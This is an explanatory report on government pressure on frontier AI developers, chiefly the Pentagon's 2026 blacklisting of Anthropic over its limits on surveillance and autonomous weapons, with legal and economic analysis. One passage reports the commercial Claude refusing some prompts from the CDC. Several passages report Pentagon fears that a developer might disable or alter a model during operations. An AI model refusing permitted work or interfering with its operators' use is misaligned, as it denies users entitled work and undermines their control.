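# Government pressure on frontier AI developers and its effects on the AI industry and policy credibility

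## Government pressure on AI developers: its forms and how its effects can be measured

A government pressures an AI company when it uses formal or informal state power to change what the company builds, who may use it and for what. Several governments pressured individual companies in 2025 and 2026. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) pressed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to drop limits on military use. In June 2026, a US export order took two Anthropic models offline. The European Union began to enforce its AI Act. China has directed its technology companies for longer than the US or the EU has.

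Most of these cases concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Customers usually reach such a model through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer keeps some control after the sale. It sets out that control in a usage policy, which lists things customers may not do with the model. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which limit their own conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several companies have issued these voluntarily since 2023, with different thresholds for danger and different promises about what happens when a model crosses one. Because developers write both kinds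 of document themselves, a government that objects to a clause can press them to change it.

### The state as buyer, licensor, compeller and persuader

As a buyer, the government can set procurement conditions, which are terms a supplier must accept to sell to it. The most important one in these cases is the "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The later dispute was over limits on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models.

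The state acts as a licensor when it grants or withholds permission, for instance to export. The June 2026 order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's most powerful models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), judged this equivalent to a blanket ban because nobody could quickly sort the users of a mass-market product by nationality.

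The state compels developers by giving orders and attaching penalties. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there for four weeks. The American power that comes up most in the cases is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to prioritise or supply goods for national defence.

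As a persuader, the state asks, criticises or hints. For example, officials may ask a developer to hand over a model for testing before release when no law requires it. This kind of informal pressure is usually called jawboning. A request carries more weight from an agency that also signs the developer's contracts or rules on its licences, and in practice the four positions are hard to separate.

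The effects of government pressure depend heavily on whether the state makes a general rule or a demand on one named firm. A general rule applies to every company that fits its description, though it seldom burdens them equally. The IMF working paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) found that, around the April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, share returns were higher for firms that combined a deep EU presence with fast AI hiring. Investors apparently thought that experience with European regulators would have some value. A demand on one firm can shift its business to competitors, who must then guess whether they will be targeted next. Froman complains that, without a federal AI statute, Washington can act only through "ad hoc legal contortions" with export controls and supply chain designations.

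A refusal to buy also differs from a punishment that reaches a company's other business. Any customer may reject terms it dislikes, and the supplier then loses only that contract. Even that loss can hurt. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms before the Anthropic dispute and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. A supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, can cause losses beyond that contract. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the designation threatened in the Pentagon's ultimatum of February 2026 would end Anthropic's federal contracts and also forbid companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic. On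 those terms, the threat is greater when a developer's customers do more government business, and even a developer that sold nothing to the government would have reason to fear it.

### Where US law separates persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution lets officials argue for their views and criticise companies, but forbids them from using state power to punish or suppress speech. The leading recent case on this boundary is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously on 30 May 2024.

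The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) sets out the allegations against Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo allegedly met an insurer that was already under investigation and let it know that it could escape liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks guidance letters about the reputational risk of links with the National Rifle Association (NRA), and several financial companies cut their ties. The Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. The test is whether a reasonable listener, seeing the whole context, would understand the official to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's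 regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The justices accepted these factors as useful but did not make them a fixed test. They emphasized authority and treated an offer of leniency as equivalent to a threat.

The use of intermediaries troubled the Court most. An official with no power over a speaker can still pressure it through the companies that do business with it, and a designation that scares away a developer's customers pressures the developer in the same way. The parallel is incomplete, though, because *Vullo* protects speech, and a developer's refusal of a contract term may not count as speech.

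The decision has also proved hard to turn into a remedy. Four weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court ruled that plaintiffs who accused federal officials of coercing social media companies had not shown standing to sue. In the NRA's own case, an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity in July 2025, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. This doctrine shields officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The NRA then asked the Supreme Court to say when a violation is obvious enough to need no near-identical precedent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*. The Court refused the appeal on 23 February 2026, leaving the NRA without a remedy. Qualified immunity does not prevent a judge from ordering officials to stop, so a company that sues early for an injunction is in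 a stronger legal position than one that sues afterwards for damages.

### The commitment problem

Companies also have to guess how a government will use its lawful powers, and they invest based on that guess. Policy credibility is the extent to which firms, investors and other states expect a government to do what it said it would and to follow rules they can know in advance.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account of why policy credibility is hard to achieve. It showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the moment can do worse than one that commits to a rule, even if the government is benevolent and well informed. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee described this as a problem of time consistency. Private parties act first, based on the policy they expect. By the time the policymaker chooses, those decisions have been made, and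 a policymaker who takes them as given ignores how expectations of the policy influenced them. In the two-period version of the model, the discretionary choice differs from the best plan by exactly that omitted effect.

Kydland and Prescott gave two everyday examples. Once someone has invented something, the efficient course is to deny the patent and let everybody copy the invention, but there would be few inventions under a government known to reason this way. In the second example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will not build levees. People build there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they are built.

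Both examples have counterparts in AI policy. A government that promises developers freedom and then restricts their models once they have invested resembles the one that withholds the patent. A government that announces rules and then postpones them creates the flood-plain problem, because firms that expect the delay have little reason to prepare. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, made this complaint about the proposed delay to the AI Act and predicted that the delay would undermine the EU's standing as a rule-setter.

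Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party to a deal invests in something that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms, knowing that the money is already spent. A government that is only a customer can hold up just the part of a developer's spending that serves government work alone, such as systems for classified networks, because the developer can sell the model itself to others. A government that licenses exports has leverage over more of the developer's spending, because the developer has no other US export authority to turn to.

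A small example with invented figures shows how this affects investment. Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train. It will earn $150 million if the government leaves it alone and $40 million if the government later restricts it. If q is the probability of restriction, the expected profit in millions is

150(1 − q) + 40q − 100 = 50 − 110q.

The developer could also wait for the government's decision and train the model only if sales are allowed. Rivals would take some customers in the meantime, so suppose the model would then earn $130 million. The expected profit from waiting is (1 − q)(130 − 100), or 30 − 30q.

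| Chance of later restriction | Expected profit, invest now ($m) | Expected profit, wait ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 39 | 27 |
| 30% | 17 | 21 |
| 50% | −5 | 15 |

The developer can expect to lose money by investing immediately if the chance of restriction is above about 45 percent. Between 25 percent and that point, investing immediately is still profitable in expectation, but waiting is better. The risk of restriction can therefore delay investment even if the government never restricts anything.

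*Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) reaches a related result for subsidies. In its opening example, a firm pays 6 to invest, earns 1 in each of two periods if it invests at once, and receives a subsidy that averages 4. If the government pays 8 in good times and nothing in bad, investing at once yields zero on average (2 − 6 + 4), while waiting to see which state arrives yields 1.5, so the firm waits. If the government instead pays 5 in good times and 3 in bad, the average subsidy is unchanged and the gain from waiting disappears. The firm is indifferent to risk, and uncertainty delays it only because waiting lets it learn the subsidy before deciding whether to invest.

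In the same example, however, the steadier promise raises the government's expected bill from 4 to 5.5, because each unit of subsidy costs it twice as much in bad times. The risk that circumstances will change is also the serious argument for discretion over AI. A model's dangers may come to light only after training, and a government that had promised never to intervene would have to break its promise or accept the danger. Kydland and Prescott's framework allows rules that depend on events, so a government can say beforehand which findings will lead to which restrictions. But people may not believe it, and Choi and colleagues assume that the government can bind itself.

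### Four outcomes and how to measure them

The cases all involve four outcomes: competition, research, investor confidence and policy credibility. Competition covers which companies gain or lose customers, including foreign companies and the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Research covers what developers and outside scientists can work on. Investor confidence is how willing investors are to fund AI companies, and at what price.

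None of these effects can be measured cleanly. For research, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation* (Tomić and Dragičević) compares patent applications and research spending before and after major EU laws. Patents are a poor record of frontier AI work, much of which ends up in code, papers or trade secrets. For investor confidence, *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) measures how much companies and analysts talk about AI on conference calls, and argues that regulatory uncertainty raises the return investors require. A higher required return lowers what investors will pay today for the same expected earnings. Credibility has to be inferred from behavior, such as whether customers arrange a second supplier or foreign governments fund their own models.

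The most common tool for putting a number on a government action is the event study, which MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains step by step. It compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement one would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market.

The prediction usually comes from the market model, α + β × (market return). The researcher estimates α, the share's usual drift, and β, its sensitivity to the market, over an earlier period that excludes the event, for example the preceding 120 days. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1 percent, the share's predicted return is 1.2 percent. If the share falls 3 percent that day, its abnormal return is −4.2 percent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the event window, often the day of the news and the day after, and checks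 whether the total is too large to be ordinary noise. The method works only if the news came as a surprise and nothing else important happened in the window.

Italy's ChatGPT ban was close to an ideal case for measuring the effects of government pressure, because it came without warning and applied only in Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar European ones. During the ban, shares of Italian companies in the sectors most exposed to generative AI fell about 9 percent relative to the comparison group, while the Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. The exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which the researchers tentatively attributed to lasting doubt about regulation.

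That is a large loss for a four-week interruption that users could bypass. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban's effect on programmers' output. In an early version of their work, which Bertomeu and colleagues cite, output recovered within days while interest in tools to bypass the block rose. Either investors were pricing in further restrictions, or something else hit those sectors in the same weeks. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports fewer forecasts by Italian analysts and wider gaps between buying and selling prices, but does not repeat the 9 percent figure.

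The American cases are much further from the ideal. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 earnings announcements by 30 companies, enough for chance price movements to average out, and warns that one or two firms can drive the result in a small sample. Pressure on a named developer gives a sample of one. If the developer is privately held, it has no daily share price, so the researcher has to use the share prices of its listed investors, suppliers and rivals.

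Other news on the same day can make the market effect of government pressure hard to measure. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how shares reacted to news about AI agents on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic and the Pentagon met over their dispute. Trading was abnormally heavy in the technology-service companies that the news threatened (0.73 on the study's logarithmic scale), but almost as heavy in the control group (0.70). No event study could isolate the effect of the Pentagon dispute on that day's market movement.

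Rapid growth in demand for AI makes the effects of government pressure even harder to infer. A company can lose government work, anger officials and report record sales in the same quarter, and the sales figure does not show what it would have earned without the pressure. Records that show how government action led to a loss are better evidence, such as a cancellation in which the customer cites the designation, or a log showing that a laboratory lost access to a model on the day of an order.

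## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and until late 2025 they accepted Anthropic's limits on its use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how this changed, and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it.

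From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

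The Pentagon did not see the limits as a danger at the time. Its counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

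In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI contracts, ordering officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to each one within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Defense One (2026) explained that, under the new clause, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

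Both sides then argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the same subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

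On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to them. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these terms were the Pentagon's "best and final" offer. Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks (O'Brien, 2026).

### The ban and the paperwork that followed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that military contractors could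 no longer do business with it.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here". By the following evening he was saying publicly that no negotiation was under way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

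Hegseth used two procurement laws. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a 2010 measure against sabotage of military computer systems. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which defines risk more broadly. The difference later mattered in court. A district judge set aside the section 3252 designation in August 2026, but the government won under FASCSA in September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

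Finally, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by early September. The district court dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court dates it to 6 March.

### The arguments over control, weapons and surveillance

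The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders answer to elected leaders and the law for military decisions, while a software supplier does not. If every supplier could forbid particular uses, officers would have to check contracts before they acted, perhaps when they had little time. The Pentagon said in a public statement on 5 March that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

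Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it would sound like a supplier deciding mid-operation whether the operation could go ahead. Amodei replied that the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". But someone still has to decide how a high-level limit applies in a particular case, and the two sides never agreed on who that should be.

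Michael also wrote that Anthropic might interrupt operations by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour if the company thought the military had crossed a red line. His evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record, which Bot Mutiny summarises, connect the episode to Palantir, a defence software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

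This fear had little technical basis as Michael first stated it. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement before use. The argument is stronger when applied to those replacements. Hegseth wanted each new model within 30 days, and Anthropic, which trains every new version of Claude, could shape or withhold the next one without altering the current one.

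Anthropic based its objection to fully autonomous weapons on the current limits of the technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's frontier models are too unreliable to choose targets alone and that their mistakes would endanger American troops and civilians. He said he had offered joint research to improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

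The Pentagon can reply that it tests what it buys and can judge a weapon's fitness for itself. Amodei had tried to answer this in a 15 January email, writing that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its own models fail. Anthropic does have that knowledge, but it could share it and leave the decision to the buyer. The argument alone therefore supports a strong warning better than a veto, although a manufacturer may ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

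A more capable model would strengthen the argument against surveillance, which does not depend on models being unreliable. Amodei pointed out that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. He argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology. A promise to obey the law therefore does not answer his objection.

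Anthropic's position is weaker on who should close the gap in the law. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or a company. Until Congress does so, the contract settles by default whether a gap in the law counts as permission, as it does under the Pentagon's term, or as a prohibition, as it does under Anthropic's.

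A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" also accepts uses that become lawful later. Some existing limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In a later memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to update its main directive on such weapons within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. This suggests the Pentagon had no urgent need to remove them, though they could still interfere with a mission in a future emergency.

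### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act power that officials use most, the priority order, would not have helped Hegseth. It requires a company to put the government's order ahead of its other work, and Rozenshtein describes it as well established, including for software. Applied to Anthropic, it would have given the Pentagon faster service but the same Claude as other customers, which would not have settled a dispute over terms.

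Under the same section of the act, the president can also require a company to accept a contract, and he can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he finds necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that officials have barely used that power since. Whether the government could use these powers to obtain Claude without its usual safeguards depends on which safeguards it wants removed.

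If the government wanted only to drop the limits in the contract, it would argue that it was ordering the same model on different terms of sale. Anthropic would argue that it offers Claude to nobody without those limits, so the order is for a product that does not exist. Federal regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because they normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. However, the Commerce Department can override those defaults. Rozenshtein thought neither side had a certain case, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

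Even if the contract were waived, the model would still refuse some requests because it was trained to. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. To remove such refusals, the government might have to order Anthropic to retrain the model, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts have grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

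The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of the requests. The FBI had relied on a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. But forced retraining would also raise the question of whether a developer's choices in training a model are speech under the First Amendment, which courts have not settled.

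The threat could work even with these questions unanswered. Because the act carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expected that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order. Using the act could also have jeopardized its renewal. It was due to expire in September 2026, and two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). President Biden had also used the act on AI developers, but only to require reports on matters such as training and safety tests, and Republicans had called even that overreach. By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation.

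### Essential and risky at the same time

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) supports his point by noting that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months despite the alleged danger, and that US forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after the president had written "We don't need it".

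The charge fails logically because a supplier can be both essential and a risk. If a hospital has only one electricity supplier, any unreliability in that supplier endangers patients. The Pentagon was in a similar position. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only AI system that could run in its classified cloud, Bloomberg Government reported. Palantir had also built Claude into the Maven command software that US forces were using in the Iran campaign. Endrias and Rozenshtein themselves grant that a vendor with the power to restrict uses during operations is a single point of failure. Hegseth's threats to take control of the product or replace its supplier can therefore be seen as two remedies for the same dependence.

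That defence accounts for some of the government's actions. A buyer who depends on a product needs time to replace it, which explains the six months. Michael's email of 4 March also makes sense, because a contract without the restrictions would have removed the problem.

The Pentagon's conduct does not fit the accusation of sabotage. If it had seriously suspected Anthropic of planning to corrupt its models, it would not have left them in combat systems for half a year or tried to sign a new contract with the company. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it. The government weakened its defence further in court by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. The US District Court for the Northern District of California observed that, if that were true, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation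 by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

The Pentagon could also end its dependence in the ordinary way, by buying from someone else and letting the contract end. The government answered that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since other companies build Claude into the products they sell to the Pentagon. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael did not mention it in his memo. It would justify only keeping Claude out of military products, a much narrower measure than Hegseth had announced.

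### How far the ban reached

The government issued four texts in about a week, and their reach varied enormously.

| Text | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All contractors, suppliers and partners of the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic |
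| Section 3252 letter, received 4 March | Pentagon buyers and contractors working on national security systems | Using Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on those systems |
| Removal order, 5 or 6 March | Pentagon offices and defence contractors | Using Anthropic products on Pentagon systems and contracts, within 180 days |

Read literally, Hegseth's post meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to write its advertisements. The ban could also have left Anthropic unable to operate, as Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out, because Amazon and Google provide its computing power and both hold Pentagon contracts. Congress had to pass a law before the government could impose comparable restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

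Section 3252 gives the defence secretary a much narrower power than that. He may exclude a supplier from competing for work on certain sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and may tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers on the evening of the ban that he lacked the authority for anything broader. After the letter arrived, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) said the letter applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

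The government's lawyers eventually conceded that the ban on all commercial activity had no basis in the statute. But at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to a court order blocking it, saying that the Pentagon would "take action as needed", and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it by late August. Because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, it could enforce an unlawful ban quietly by passing over companies that ignored it, and those companies would have trouble proving why they had lost the work.

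Contractors responded differently to the conflicting texts. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence. Lockheed Martin, whose main business is defence, said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other suppliers, according to O'Brien and Toropin. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of being associated with it.

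## The two court rulings on the Anthropic blacklist

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. It had to file in two courts because Hegseth had excluded it under two laws. Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit the sole power to review exclusions under FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713), so Anthropic filed that case there directly, without going through a trial court. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in federal district court in San Francisco, where it also challenged the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

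The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked all three measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war. AEI, a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time that the outcomes differed partly because two different statutes were involved.

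### What each law requires

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared attacks through a globalised supply chain. The section covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert the system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials. He must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the supplier no right to advance notice. The US District Court for the Northern District of California presumed this was because Congress had in mind foreign saboteurs, who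 generally have no right to due process.

FASCSA has a wider definition. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the threat can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs to "deny" users its functions. The secretary must again find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. He must also notify the supplier and let it respond first, unless he finds an urgent national security interest, an exception Hegseth invoked.

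### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Retaliation is the main issue in her 59-page ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

A plaintiff alleging First Amendment retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

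The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract negotiation. Lin, citing *Vullo* among other cases, rejected this because Anthropic had argued publicly about the limits on government use of frontier AI. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. As evidence of motive, she cited Hegseth's post, which had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and a memo in which Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

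The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and officials first mentioned a designation after the dispute had become public. Meanwhile, Michael was still negotiating by email. This suggested to Lin that officials could accept Anthropic's private position but objected to the publicity.

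Courts usually give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it governs. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told other companies to boycott it. She added that the government would also have lost under the more lenient test.

Lin also found no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael repeated his warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says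 Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so only the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic set it apart from other AI vendors.

Officials' later conduct did not suggest much fear either. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

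The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and he left the required discussion out of his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to advance notice, because the label damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and the government had shown no emergency.

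*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that Lin entered final judgment and vacated (cancelled) the designation. She also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to have Hegseth's order to contractors cancelled and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the president's ban. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. But MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the Pentagon kept its right to choose a different AI vendor by lawful means. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, so the ruling leaves open whether a president could order a similar ban for reasons unrelated to speech.

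Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from the vendor, which Lin allowed, but it does not justify a ban covering civilian agencies or a boycott by private companies.

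### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. The split was already visible in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Henderson spoke of a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

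In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. He held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that FASCSA covers. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do, so it can deny the Pentagon functions it wants. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in *Bot Mutiny*).

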